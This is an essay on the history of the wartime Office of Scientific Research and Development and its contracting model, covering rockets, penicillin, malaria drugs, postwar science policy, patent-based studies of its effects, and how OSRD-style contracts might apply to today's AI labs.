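Caltech's rocket project departed further from the idea of a research contract than any committee's conflict of interest did. Under the physicist Charles Lauritsen, Caltech both studied rockets and manufactured them for the armed services, chiefly the Navy.

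The difficulty was the propellant, a thick stick of smokeless powder that had to burn evenly. American factories usually softened the powder with a solvent, pressed it into shape and let the solvent evaporate. This worked well for the small grains used in guns, but the solvent escaped too slowly from a thick stick. Lauritsen's group instead pressed the powder without solvent, as the British did, and built its own equipment. Once the group had working presses, the quickest way to get rockets to the Navy was to keep using them.

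This was the same problem the Radiation Laboratory had with microwave radar, but Caltech went further into production. The contract's general wording allowed this, and the government reimbursed costs, so Caltech did not have to risk its own money on a factory. The arrangement also put a university in charge of hazardous industrial work that it had no use for in peacetime. In November 1943 the Navy established a test station in the California desert near Inyokern, where Caltech could try its rockets at full range, and gradually took over the program.

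Writers sometimes confuse Lauritsen's project with another one at Caltech when they describe the funding. Gross and Sampat write that most of the rocket division's money went to Caltech to support laboratories such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. That laboratory grew out of a separate group, led by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, which developed rockets to help heavily loaded aircraft take off. The Army began supporting the group in 1939 and sponsored the laboratory until it passed to NASA in 1958. OSRD's large contract was for Lauritsen's project, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory should not be counted among the institutions OSRD created, although Caltech managed both.

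### Penicillin

Drug companies did a good deal of war research with little or no contract money. In July 1941 the Oxford scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley came to the United States to find someone who could produce penicillin in quantity. They had shown that it could cure infections, but the mold made so little that treating a single patient was a major undertaking. A. N. Richards, the pharmacologist who chaired OSRD's medical branch, encouraged companies including Merck, Squibb and Pfizer to work on penicillin.

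The companies paid for most of their own early research on producing penicillin because they hoped to sell it in peacetime. But they also had a reason to hold back, since expensive equipment for growing mold might become worthless if chemists found a way to synthesize the drug.

Researchers at the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, made one of the most important advances when they found that the mold produced far more penicillin if they fed it corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. They also found a better strain on a moldy cantaloupe. Companies then learned to grow the mold throughout large stirred tanks instead of only on the surface of shallow trays or bottles. Pfizer opened a big plant with such tanks in Brooklyn in March 1944.

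| Year | US penicillin output (billions of units) |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | about 6,800 |

Penicillin output rose more than 300-fold in two years. OSRD deserves some of the credit for bringing companies in early, organizing clinical trials and helping researchers exchange information. But as Gross and Sampat note, it did less for manufacturing than other agencies such as the War Production Board, which coordinated the expansion. Penicillin's success therefore owes more to government coordination and private investment than to OSRD's research contracts.

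The medical branch put much more of its own effort into synthesis. Drug companies accepted token contracts for this work, which covered little of what they spent. The contracts were still useful because they brought the companies into an organized exchange of results. Gross and Sampat describe how OSRD tried to circulate information among penicillin researchers without exposing what companies regarded as proprietary.

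The chemists failed to find a practical way to synthesize penicillin. They were not certain of the molecule's structure until 1945, when the Oxford crystallographer Dorothy Hodgkin and her colleagues established it with X-rays. At its center is a ring of four atoms that breaks apart easily, so many of the standard ways of assembling a molecule would have destroyed it. John Sheehan of MIT achieved a full synthesis in 1957, but manufacturers continued to rely on mold.

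Trying to synthesize penicillin was still reasonable, because in 1942 nobody knew whether mold could produce enough for an army, and chemists had synthesized other natural drugs. The effort was a hedge, like pursuing several methods of separating uranium at once. The main harm may have been delay, if the prospect of a cheap synthetic product made companies slower to build plants for growing mold, but nobody can say how long any delay lasted.

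Penicillin is also the best case for one part of Kilgore's plan, an office that could compel companies to share secret processes. Several companies were solving the same fermentation problems at once, and each had an interest in guarding what it learned, so compulsion might have spread good methods faster. But the companies were spending their own money because they expected to benefit later. If they had known in 1941 that the government could license their methods to every competitor, they would have wanted it to pay for much more of the research and the plants.

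### Malaria firms that signed nothing

The malaria program relied even less on formal agreements with companies. When Japan captured Java in March 1942, the Allies lost the source of most of the world's quinine, the standard treatment. The main substitute, Atabrine, upset soldiers' stomachs and turned their skin yellow, and many avoided taking it. OSRD's medical branch set out to find the right dose of Atabrine and a better drug.

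Researchers examined thousands of compounds, many of them from drug companies that had already made them for other purposes. According to Gross and Sampat, the program's coordinators tracked the candidates and distributed them among investigators to cover the possibilities and avoid testing the same compound twice. Many participating companies never signed an OSRD contract.

The patent terms may have put the companies off, since medical contracts normally used the short form. A company that sent in a sample without a contract could have it tested and keep its claim to the compound. Cost may be a simpler and equally important explanation. Supplying a few grams of an existing chemical cost a company very little, so it had no large expense for OSRD to reimburse and little reason to sign a contract.

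Through the informal system, OSRD got access to compounds it might not otherwise have seen, but it could not oblige a company to send its most promising ones. Even so, the researchers worked out how to use Atabrine more effectively, and their tests established the value of chloroquine, which German chemists had first made in 1934 and put aside. Chloroquine came too late to make much difference in the war but became a standard malaria treatment afterward.

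Kilgore's 1943 bill could easily have disrupted this exchange. The federal government paid for many of the tests, so the bill would have covered their results. A company might have kept its patent on a chemical but lost control of its use against malaria, the only use that made the chemical valuable. The safest course for a company with a promising compound would have been to withhold it from testing.

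## Closing OSRD and measuring its effects, 1944 to 2026

Bush was planning to close OSRD while researchers it funded were still testing chloroquine. He regarded it as a temporary war agency. Its scientists had accepted secrecy and assigned problems because of the war, and Science History Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Vannevar Bush* notes that they now wanted to return to their own institutions and research. OSRD had also placed large contracts without competitive bids, often on the advice of people whose employers received the money. Congress had tolerated this in an emergency but was unlikely to do so for long in peacetime. In 1945 Bush also called for lifting the wartime controls.

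The Radiation Laboratory at MIT closed on December 31, 1945. OSRD lasted two more years, mainly to settle its accounts and patents. By then the Navy, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over many of its remaining research contracts, according to *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023).

Congress created the Office of Naval Research in August 1946, and its first chief was Admiral Bowen, who had lost his fight with Bush five years earlier. The Navy paid universities for research under contracts much like OSRD's. The National Institutes of Health took over medical projects from OSRD and built a grant program around them. The agency's budget grew from about $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966.

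### The Bush report and the National Science Foundation

Bush wanted a new civilian agency to support science in peacetime. In November 1944 Roosevelt asked him, in a letter Bush had helped draft, how the country could apply OSRD's experience after the war. Bush appointed committees to work on the answer. Backhouse and Maas describe how economists and historians, including the radar historian Henry Guerlac, collaborated on one committee's report in early 1945.

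Bush's report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, published in July 1945, proposed a National Research Foundation to pay for basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in view. Scientists would run it and choose the best researchers and institutions. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and argued that industry would not pay for enough of it because so little of it was commercial. This was an odd conclusion to draw from OSRD, which had paid almost entirely for applied research on problems the services needed to solve. But Bush argued that the wartime work had used up prewar knowledge and that somebody had to replace it.

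Senator Kilgore had already proposed a National Science Foundation in 1944, after his wartime bills failed. It would have funded basic and applied research on social and economic problems, spread the money widely among regions and institutions, kept patents publicly owned and answered to elected officials. He had good reason to worry about distribution, since MIT, Harvard and Caltech had received nearly half of OSRD's money.

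Congress argued about these plans for five years. The hardest issue was who would appoint the director. Bush wanted a board of scientists to do it, while President Truman insisted on doing it himself. In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. Truman vetoed it that August, objecting that it would let essentially private citizens decide how to spend large amounts of public money. OSRD had worked in much the same way, except that its director answered to the President.

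Truman signed a compromise bill in May 1950 that let the President appoint both the director and the board of the National Science Foundation. The foundation concentrated on basic research, as Bush had wanted, but other agencies had taken over most of the field while Congress debated. Its budget for its first full year was $3.5 million, little more than half of what NDRC had spent in its first year a decade earlier. The historian Daniel Kevles called the foundation a "puny partner" in federal research.

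### Did fast contracting weaken civilian control?

Bush had also wanted civilians to keep a major role in military research. In *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Owens argues that the methods that let OSRD start quickly also led to an uncontrolled expansion that defeated this aim. Events after 1945 offer a test of his argument.

A good deal of evidence supports him. OSRD had shown that a government office could obtain first-class research from a university without owning a laboratory or employing a scientist. After the war the armed services copied its contract on a large scale, but without the civilian committee that had supervised it. Gross and Sampat find that government-funded patenting grew rapidly after the war in the places and fields that OSRD had supported, and that defense research accounted for all of this growth.

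The wartime leaders also tried to preserve their role, and failed in a way that fits Owens's argument. In 1945 they set up a Research Board for National Security under the National Academy of Sciences, with Karl Compton as chairman, to direct long-range weapons research. The Bureau of the Budget objected to giving a private body control over public spending, and Roosevelt blocked the transfer of money. Relying on a small group of trusted scientists had been a great advantage in 1940, but by 1945 officials thought this arrangement lacked accountability.

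But contracts alone did not put the military in charge. OSRD, a civilian agency, had used them for five years while civilians chose the projects, because Congress funded the agency directly. In his next post, Bush chaired the Research and Development Board from 1947 to 1948. The board was supposed to coordinate research across the services, but it had no research funds, so it could criticize a program but could not pay for an alternative. The Cold War also gave the services much larger budgets, especially after fighting began in Korea in 1950. The services would probably have dominated federal research even if Bush had built government laboratories during World War II.

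The expansion was also subject to some political control. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that the number of university scientists, PhD production and research output fell as the military withdrew from university research in the 1970s. Young scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. In the most affected fields, defense patents that drew on science rose at first but fell in the long run.

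This makes Owens's thesis more persuasive as an account of dependence than of lost control. Politicians could still cut military research at universities, but only by damaging institutions that had come to depend on it. The contract method made that dependence easy to create, but the lack of civilian oversight had more to do with who controlled the funding after 1945.

### Overhead from the 1950s to 2026

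Like OSRD, its successors had to choose between flat overhead rates and rates based on each contractor's accounts. Rates based on accounts are more accurate, but they take a lot of auditing and give universities less reason to economize on buildings and administration.

The government has tried both flat and negotiated rates for overhead. The National Institutes of Health paid a flat 8 percent of direct costs in the early 1950s, 15 percent from 1958 and 20 percent from 1963. It then moved to rates that the government negotiated with each institution. In 1991, after a dispute over Stanford's charges, which had included depreciation on a yacht, the government limited the administrative part of university overhead to 26 percent but set no similar limit for buildings and equipment.

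In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would pay every institution an overhead rate of 15 percent. Many large research universities had negotiated rates above 50 percent. The agency said that about $9 billion of the $35 billion it spent on grants in 2023 had gone to overhead. The cap could have meant billions in cuts, according to the Harvard Gazette's *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here's how it got started* (2025).

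OSRD's terms were much closer to the negotiated rates than to the cap. A university with $20,000 in salaries and $8,000 in other direct costs received $10,000 for overhead at OSRD's standard rate, and would get $4,200 under a 15 percent cap. The percentages are not directly comparable, because modern rates apply to most direct costs, not just salaries and wages.

States, universities and medical schools sued, and a federal judge in Boston blocked the cap. An appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026 because Congress had barred the agency, through spending laws, from replacing negotiated rates. Judges also blocked similar caps at the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation in 2025. Meanwhile, university associations proposed a new system that would charge more of these expenses to individual projects.

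The courts ruled on who could change the terms and did not decide how much overhead is fair. OSRD's postwar review of its largest contractors gives good reason to check universities' accounts but little support for one low rate, since even OSRD had paid some contractors too little.

### Comparing places and technologies

Historians had long credited OSRD with changing American science, but nobody had measured its effect on later invention until Gross and Sampat tried to, using the agency's own files. Their study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2023, and a September 2022 working paper describes the data and methods at length.

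The working paper covers 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. People working under those contracts reported 7,910 inventions and produced 2,637 patents and 2,463 scientific publications. The economists added patents from the Manhattan Project and a few other sources, bringing the total to 3,137 patents. They matched these to data on all American patents granted between 1920 and 1979, including where the inventors lived.

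Their unit of comparison is a cluster, meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. The share was 45.5 percent for communications in Middlesex County and 6.8 percent for communications in Essex County, New Jersey. The economists then asked whether clusters with larger shares grew faster after the war. In simplified form, their main equation is:

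ln(patents in a year) = cluster effect + year effect + β × ln(OSRD share) + error

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, such as Middlesex County's long-standing lead over its neighbors, and the year effect removes nationwide rises and falls in patenting. The coefficient β, which can vary by year, measures how much more patenting had grown since 1930 in clusters with a larger OSRD share. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the share, it leaves out clusters with no OSRD patents. A second version sorts clusters into four groups by OSRD share and compares each group with clusters that had no OSRD patents.

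OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the comparison depends on the argument that military needs determined where the money went, rather than a field's long-term commercial promise. Gross explained the reasoning in *The roots of US innovation clusters* (American Economic Association, 2024). Places with better researchers and facilities were already more inventive before the war, but they were not pulling further ahead. The study subtracts that prewar gap and tests whether it widened.

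Middlesex County shows the pattern clearly. Its patenting was fairly steady in the 1930s, roughly doubled during the war, and fell back to its earlier level afterward. It rose sharply in the 1950s and by the mid-1960s was about twice its prewar level. In communications, patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, and by 1965 was more than ten times its prewar level.

### The main estimates

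Across the country, clusters with large and small OSRD shares grew at similar rates before 1940 and diverged afterward. The working paper's results for patents without government funding are the most useful because they exclude both OSRD's own patents and later military ones. The last column below shows each coefficient as the effect of doubling a cluster's OSRD share.

| Period | Coefficient (β) | Extra patenting from doubling the OSRD share |
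|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 | −0.006 | about zero |
| 1940–44 | −0.003 | about zero |
| 1945–49 | 0.026 | 2 percent |
| 1950–54 | 0.084 | 6 percent |
| 1955–59 | 0.133 | 10 percent |
| 1960–64 | 0.193 | 14 percent |
| 1965–70 | 0.221 | 17 percent |

Suppose OSRD funded 5 percent of the wartime patents in one electronics cluster and 10 percent in another, and that the two were otherwise alike. If the first cluster filed 100 private patents a year in the late 1960s, the second would be expected to file:

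100 × 2^0.221 ≈ 117

The margin of error runs from about 110 to 124. The estimate for 1945–49 is too small to distinguish from zero, so the private gains appeared only in the 1950s. They kept growing until the data ended in 1970.

The economists themselves describe a larger effect. They write that, for all patents, doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. A 30 percent gain from doubling would require a coefficient of about 0.38. They may have read the coefficient directly as the gain from a doubling, which would overstate the gain. Their conclusion that the gap was widening does not depend on how the coefficient is read.

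The gap was larger for the quarter of clusters with the highest OSRD shares. By 1970, their patenting was 60 percent higher than if they had followed the trend of clusters with no OSRD patents. In their conclusion, the economists give a figure of 40 to 50 percent for treated clusters in general.

These gains occurred entirely in the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mostly in electrical and electronic technology. OSRD therefore seems to have strengthened existing centers of invention rather than creating new ones. Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore was right to worry about concentration, but add that nobody knows whether spreading the research more evenly would have worked as well in wartime.

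### Testing other explanations

The pattern remained when the economists repeated the analysis without leading states such as Massachusetts and California, so the result doesn't depend only on a few famous places. It also remained when they adjusted for population, gave more weight to frequently cited patents, and replaced counties with larger metropolitan areas.

Most of the growth came from firms that had not produced an OSRD patent, and patents that cited OSRD patents did not account for it, so the growth was not simply OSRD's contractors continuing to develop their wartime inventions. Some of these firms were new to patenting. Others moved in from different fields in the same county, or from other counties in the same field. Over time, the largest firm in a typical cluster held a smaller share of its patents. Inventors in these clusters also cited local patents more often, which suggests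 they were learning from their neighbors.

The economists interpret this as a self-reinforcing process in which wartime research left a place with skilled people and firms, which attracted more of both. They found no effect on the number of PhDs that local universities awarded, though they could measure this only for whole counties. Counties with more OSRD research were more likely to have a federally funded research center after the war.

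The most serious alternative explanation for the growth is Cold War spending, since many of the same places won military research contracts in the 1950s and 1960s. When the economists controlled for each cluster's share of government-funded patents after the war, the effect of OSRD hardly changed. It was also similar in clusters with many such patents and clusters with few.

This check is reassuring but incomplete, because it covers the research the government paid for but not the equipment it bought. A firm near Boston might have invented a new circuit with its own money because it expected to sell thousands of radar sets to the Air Force. Its patent would count as private, although military demand was the reason for the invention. A better test would include data on military purchases by place and industry.

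The economists also studied employment and new firms. They estimate that in 1980, counties that had produced OSRD patents related to a particular electrical industry had roughly 90 percent more jobs in that industry than counties that had not. This evidence is weaker than the patent evidence because they had no comparable employment figures from before the war. They also found that counties with OSRD patents gained more new firms in related industries in each decade after 1940. But these counties were already slightly ahead in the 1930s, and the data include only firms that survived until 1980.

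To see whether invention in the country as a whole changed direction, the economists compared American patenting with British and French patenting in 131 technical classes. In the classes where OSRD had been most active, American patenting rose over 40 percent more after the war. Britain ran large wartime research programs in some of the same fields, including radar, which probably made the difference look smaller. France spent most of the war under occupation, and its losses may have made the difference look larger.

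*Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*, a November 2026 working paper by Gross and Maria Roche, examines the effect on whole industries. Sampat co-wrote a 2022 version with them under the same title. For that project, the three economists matched researchers at the Radiation Laboratory and Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory to their patents by hand. Gross and Sampat cite the 2022 version as evidence that coordinated wartime programs laid the foundations for postwar industries.

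### What the comparisons leave open

These results compare places that received more wartime research with places that received less, so they do not show that contracts worked better than government laboratories or a takeover of private companies would have. The patent data also mix contract research with government laboratory research, because they include the Manhattan Project. They count inventors in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, the address of many Los Alamos patents, in the same way as inventors at a private radio company. Testing the contract system itself would require similar places where the government spent similar amounts, but through its own laboratories in some and through contractors in others.

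The estimates are also relative. If a company moved its research from Ohio to Massachusetts after the war, the gap between the two places would grow even if the company invented nothing extra. Some research may have moved in this way, because patenting declined after the war in clusters with small OSRD shares. The economists acknowledge that they cannot separate new activity from activity that moved, so the estimates do not measure the national return on OSRD's $536 million.

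In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) use all the significant postwar changes in research appropriations for five major federal agencies to estimate national returns. They estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense research and conclude that the government has spent much too little on it. This figure shouldn't be applied to OSRD, which spent nearly all its money on military problems. Lane reviews evidence from rearmament in *Defense Promotion and Industrial Development* and finds that public support more often adds to private research than replaces it, but that results are weaker in defense than in civilian fields. He warns against assuming that military research will benefit the wider economy. OSRD may have been unusual because so much of its work was in electronics, just before civilian demand for electronics grew enormously.

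Patents also measure weapons research poorly. A patent count gives a minor improvement to an antenna the same weight as a central part of the proximity fuze, and it doesn't measure how many aircraft the fuze brought down. Patents are an even worse measure of medical research, because many medical researchers disapproved of them. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* describes work ranging from antibiotics to blood substitutes. A better dose of Atabrine could keep thousands of soldiers out of the hospital without producing a patent. OSRD was meant to help win the war, and the combat records of radar and the fuze are better evidence of whether it did than any count of patents in 1970.

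### COVID-19 and the limits of the model

Gross and Sampat compared the war with a modern emergency, the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, they argue that crisis research has different aims from ordinary research, since speed and coordination matter more. In their history of OSRD, they say that its approach is probably most relevant to acute crises, in which losses can get out of control without a quick answer.

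The American government's vaccine program in 2020 resembled parts of the wartime effort. It supported several vaccines at once and paid for manufacturing before trials had finished, much as the Navy had ordered fuzes when barely half of them worked. Terms also varied by company. Moderna took federal money for development, while Pfizer paid for its own development and accepted a $1.95 billion advance order for 100 million doses. Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020, within a year of the first reported cases.

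But the pandemic raised dozens of research problems besides vaccines, including treatments, tests and the way the virus spread. Gross and Sampat think the United States might have done better with one organization managing research on all of them, as OSRD did for weapons and military medicine. Britain's experience with treatments partly supports this view. A large trial across its hospitals showed by June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Coordination clearly helped, but Britain achieved it through its national health service and a well-designed trial, without creating a research agency like OSRD.

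The two economists also give reasons why the model might not transfer. In 1940 the federal government paid for very little outside research, so OSRD filled a clear gap. By 2020 the country had large research agencies, experienced companies and established ways to fund them, many of which descended from OSRD. A new central agency would have had to work around these organizations or take over some of their duties. Political divisions would have made that harder than it was for Bush, who needed the support of only one President and a few senior officers.

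They are more cautious about climate change. They argue that OSRD is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project because climate change also requires research on many different problems. But OSRD had customers who knew roughly what they needed and could order it by the thousand. Millions of households and companies would have to adopt new energy technology, and most would compare its price with that of the technology they already use. Bush once called OSRD's experience a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings," but in *Science, the Endless Frontier* he did not recommend its methods for any of them.

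## How AI labs differ from the wartime contractors

Others have since applied Bush's work to AI and to science policy in general. The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a July report to the President on American science, begins by recalling Roosevelt's letter to Bush and the report that answered it. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), by SCSP, a policy group concerned with technological competition, calls OSRD's contracts "the seed of everything that followed." But SCSP thinks a premise of Bush's 1945 report no longer holds. Bush expected universities to make discoveries and industry to apply them, whereas companies now have the most advanced research tools.

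The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that comparing AI to wartime uranium enrichment and the Moon landings is misleading, because the government planned and scheduled those projects in detail, while the leading AI researchers have moved to a few private labs. The point about planning fits the Manhattan Project better than OSRD, which gave contractors a problem and let them choose the method. The best physicists of 1940 also worked outside the government, but mostly for universities, which had nothing to sell, whereas AI labs have commercial interests to protect.

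### Money

In the year to June 1943, OSRD spent $142.5 million, more than four times what Bush estimated that all American universities and medical schools had spent on research in 1940. OSRD's commitments to MIT averaged about $21 million a year over five years, or roughly 70 percent of that 1940 total. If MIT accounted for a tenth of the 1940 total, its OSRD work was about seven times its earlier research budget.

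AI labs don't depend on federal money in this way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year. The total mixes two accounting methods. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales like this. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's figure at $50 billion, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's method.

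Reported revenue is a safer basis for comparison than a run rate. Anthropic's reported revenue was $16.956 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.382 billion in the same months of 2025 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

The Defense Department's recent awards suggest how large a research contract might be. In July 2025 CDAO (2025), the department's AI office, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The contracts ran for two years, according to Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, so each was worth at most $25 million a quarter. As a share of Anthropic's revenue, that was:

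July–September 2025: 25 ÷ 1,382 = 1.8 percent

July–September 2026: 25 ÷ 16,956 = 0.15 percent

By the summer of 2026, the full $200 million equaled about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue. OSRD's total spending, in 2022 dollars, equaled about seven weeks of it. The government has fallen out with Anthropic, but the comparison would be similar for any lab of that size.

Research money therefore gives the government much less influence over a lab than OSRD had over a university. But industrial firms are a fairer comparison. Ten firms shared 12.5 percent of OSRD's money, or less than $7 million each for the whole war, a small sum for a company the size of General Electric. Firms still took part once NDRC improved the patent terms, and some later won much larger production orders from the Army and Navy.

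The labs also have large bills. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A government could offer a lab something it needs by promising large purchases or helping to provide electricity, but reimbursing the cost of a research project would make little difference to the lab.

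### Tools, expertise and the number of labs

OSRD often had to pay to develop a capability, such as microwave engineering, before using it. AI labs already have models, staff and access to data centers, so a government can start faster than NDRC did.

Contract records support the view that AI labs' work for the Pentagon strongly resembles work under OSRD. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages about the 2025 awards through a lawsuit, and Biddle (2026) describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting," and those prototypes became the basis of tools the Pentagon now runs on classified networks. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, much like the one OSRD's liaison officers arranged between laboratories and the services. Sophia Goodfriend,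 a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon.

The government is less able to judge AI labs' work than it was to judge the wartime contractors'. OSRD's sections consisted of specialists who could tell whether a contractor was making progress. Today, many of the people best able to assess a lab's proposal work for that lab or one of its competitors. OSRD's advisers had conflicts of interest too, but an MIT physicist could review Caltech's plans without learning a rival company's trade secrets. Gross and Sampat also know of no standby agency that could coordinate research in a crisis as OSRD did.

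There are also far fewer organizations to choose from. About 330 companies and institutions were working for NDRC in March 1944. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading lab, writes that only three or four organizations can build the most advanced AI models, and that they overtake one another within weeks or even days.

Rivalry among AI labs suits OSRD's practice of paying several groups to work on the same problem, as the Defense Department did with its four awards. But a lab's refusal does more harm when there are so few alternatives. The department broke with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits on military use. Eight months later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

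AI models also go out of date much faster than wartime equipment did. The SCR-584 radar was still valuable in combat three years after its first trial, but jhallard expects a model handed over to the government to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months. A final report or a single delivery would soon lose its value, so the government would need continuing access to new models. Short, renewable contracts like OSRD's could provide this access if they covered each new model as well as the research.

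### One customer or a billion users

Radio companies had sold to civilians before the war, but during the war the Army and Navy bought nearly all the radar these companies made. AI labs have a wider market. More than a billion people now use AI, and the number of Anthropic customers paying $100,000 or more rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in a year.

These customers make contracting easier because they pay for research that the government would otherwise have to fund, as with penicillin. But they also make a lab reluctant to lend its best people. Use of a lab's products provides data for training the next model and revenue for the computers it needs, so moving staff to a government project could slow the main business. Physics departments did not face this problem when their professors left to work on radar, because they had no customers to lose.

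The military may also want a different product than other customers do. According to The Intercept (2026), the Defense Department asked OpenAI for a version of its AI with "minimal refusal rates," meaning one that would turn down as few of the department's requests as possible. This was closer to an order for equipment than to an OSRD research contract, whose performance clause required only an investigation and a report and so would not have guaranteed such a model.

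A lab also has to consider how its other customers will react to its dealings with the government. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a warning that government orders against a lab could lead foreign customers to look for suppliers in their own countries, although Europe had no real alternative. The wartime radio companies had no comparable foreign business to lose by working for the Army.

Anthropic's ownership could make bargaining even harder. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the directors, and the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Offering a higher price might therefore not settle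 a disagreement about how the government uses a model.

### Applying the patent clauses to AI

Patents were the main property at issue between OSRD and its contractors. An AI lab's most valuable property is usually its models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A lab also has training methods, which it mostly keeps secret instead of patenting. It owns or rents a lot of computing capacity as well.

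Suppose a lab spent $5 billion training a model, and the Navy pays it $50 million to adapt the model for analyzing sonar recordings. OSRD's two patent clauses might work as follows.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The lab keeps them, and the Navy gets only the access it needs to use the adaptation | The lab would have to keep them out of the contract to be sure of owning them |
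| Adapted weights | The lab owns them, and the Navy uses them for defense without a royalty | The government decides who owns them |
| Training methods developed for the project | The lab owns them, and the government can use them for defense | The government can own them and license them to competitors |
| Computing capacity | The lab supplies it, and the Navy pays for the time | The government supplies it, which strengthens its claim to the results |

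Even the long form would be harder to apply to weights than to a patent. A patent describes an invention publicly, so another manufacturer often needs only permission to get started. Even with permission, the Navy could not use secret weights unless the lab provided a copy or ran the model for it.

The long form's license was also irrevocable and set no limits on how the government could use an invention for defense. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A lab with such limits could not sign OSRD's long form unchanged, although the wartime companies had wanted that clause.

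The short form creates a different problem, because the government could gain control of nearly the whole product by paying 1 percent of the cost. The adapted weights contain most or all of what the original model learned, whereas a patent on an improved antenna did not give the government a radio company's earlier patents. Engineers can sometimes store an adaptation as a small separate file that works only with the original model. The Navy could then own that file while the lab kept the original, so each would own roughly what it had paid for.

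The Navy would still need the lab's help. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Defense Department needs rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems so that it can respond to new threats and make sure new training data do not harm performance. The lab's next model might also make the Navy's version obsolete. A useful contract would therefore have to require the lab to adapt later models, at a price the two sides could settle in advance.

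Training methods fit the patent clauses least well. According to jhallard, no reliable formula exists for building a leading model, and much depends on what a handful of researchers know. A lab could report its methods as OSRD required, but the Navy might learn as little from the report as radio factories learned from drawings of microwave radar. If the short form let the government license those methods to competitors, labs would have the same objection firms had in 1940. A long-form license for methods developed under the contract, with government engineers working alongside the lab's staff, would probably be the most practical arrangement.

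Computing capacity is physical property, so the government could rent it by the hour or build its own. If the government built a data center and paid a lab to train a new model there, its claim to the weights would be as strong as its claim to inventions from the big university laboratories had been. If the lab supplied the capacity, its suppliers and investors might also be involved in the negotiations. Amazon and Alphabet, for example, both sell Anthropic computing power and own large stakes in it. Computers are also easier to requisition than know-how. Lawfare notes, in discussing the dispute over Anthropic's safety limits, that the main American law for directing industry in an emergency has powers designed for steel mills and tank factories.

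### Staff

The armed forces drafted more than ten million men during the war, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. Gross and Sampat quote Conant's explanation that people "outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." War research also gave younger scientists a better chance of a draft deferment. The United States has had no draft since 1973, and most AI researchers can serve their country or pursue interesting work without joining a military project.

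AI researchers' high pay would also make OSRD's contract terms hard to use. Meta has offered leading researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. Twenty researchers earning $10 million a year each would be paid $100 million for a six-month project, and OSRD's standard overhead for firms, 100 percent of labor costs, would add another $100 million. The $200 million total would reach the ceiling of one of the 2025 awards before the lab had paid for any computing. A modern contract would need another way to calculate overhead.

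Money may not persuade the most important researchers. Many already have $10 million or more, and California's rules on employment contracts let them move easily between competitors. Senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they disagreed with the company about safety. In a thought experiment, jhallard imagines a few senior researchers leaving after the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals, so that the lab has to reorganize its teams and all its work slows down. The scientists' bargaining over Los Alamos shows that such a risk is real. The risk of losing researchers is also a reason to prefer contracts to compulsion, as it was in 1940.

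Some lab employees want the government to be involved in AI. Over 1,300 of them signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. They may still refuse to work on weapons. A government might find many more volunteers for research on AI safety or cyberdefense than for autonomous weapons, and could write separate contracts for each kind of work.

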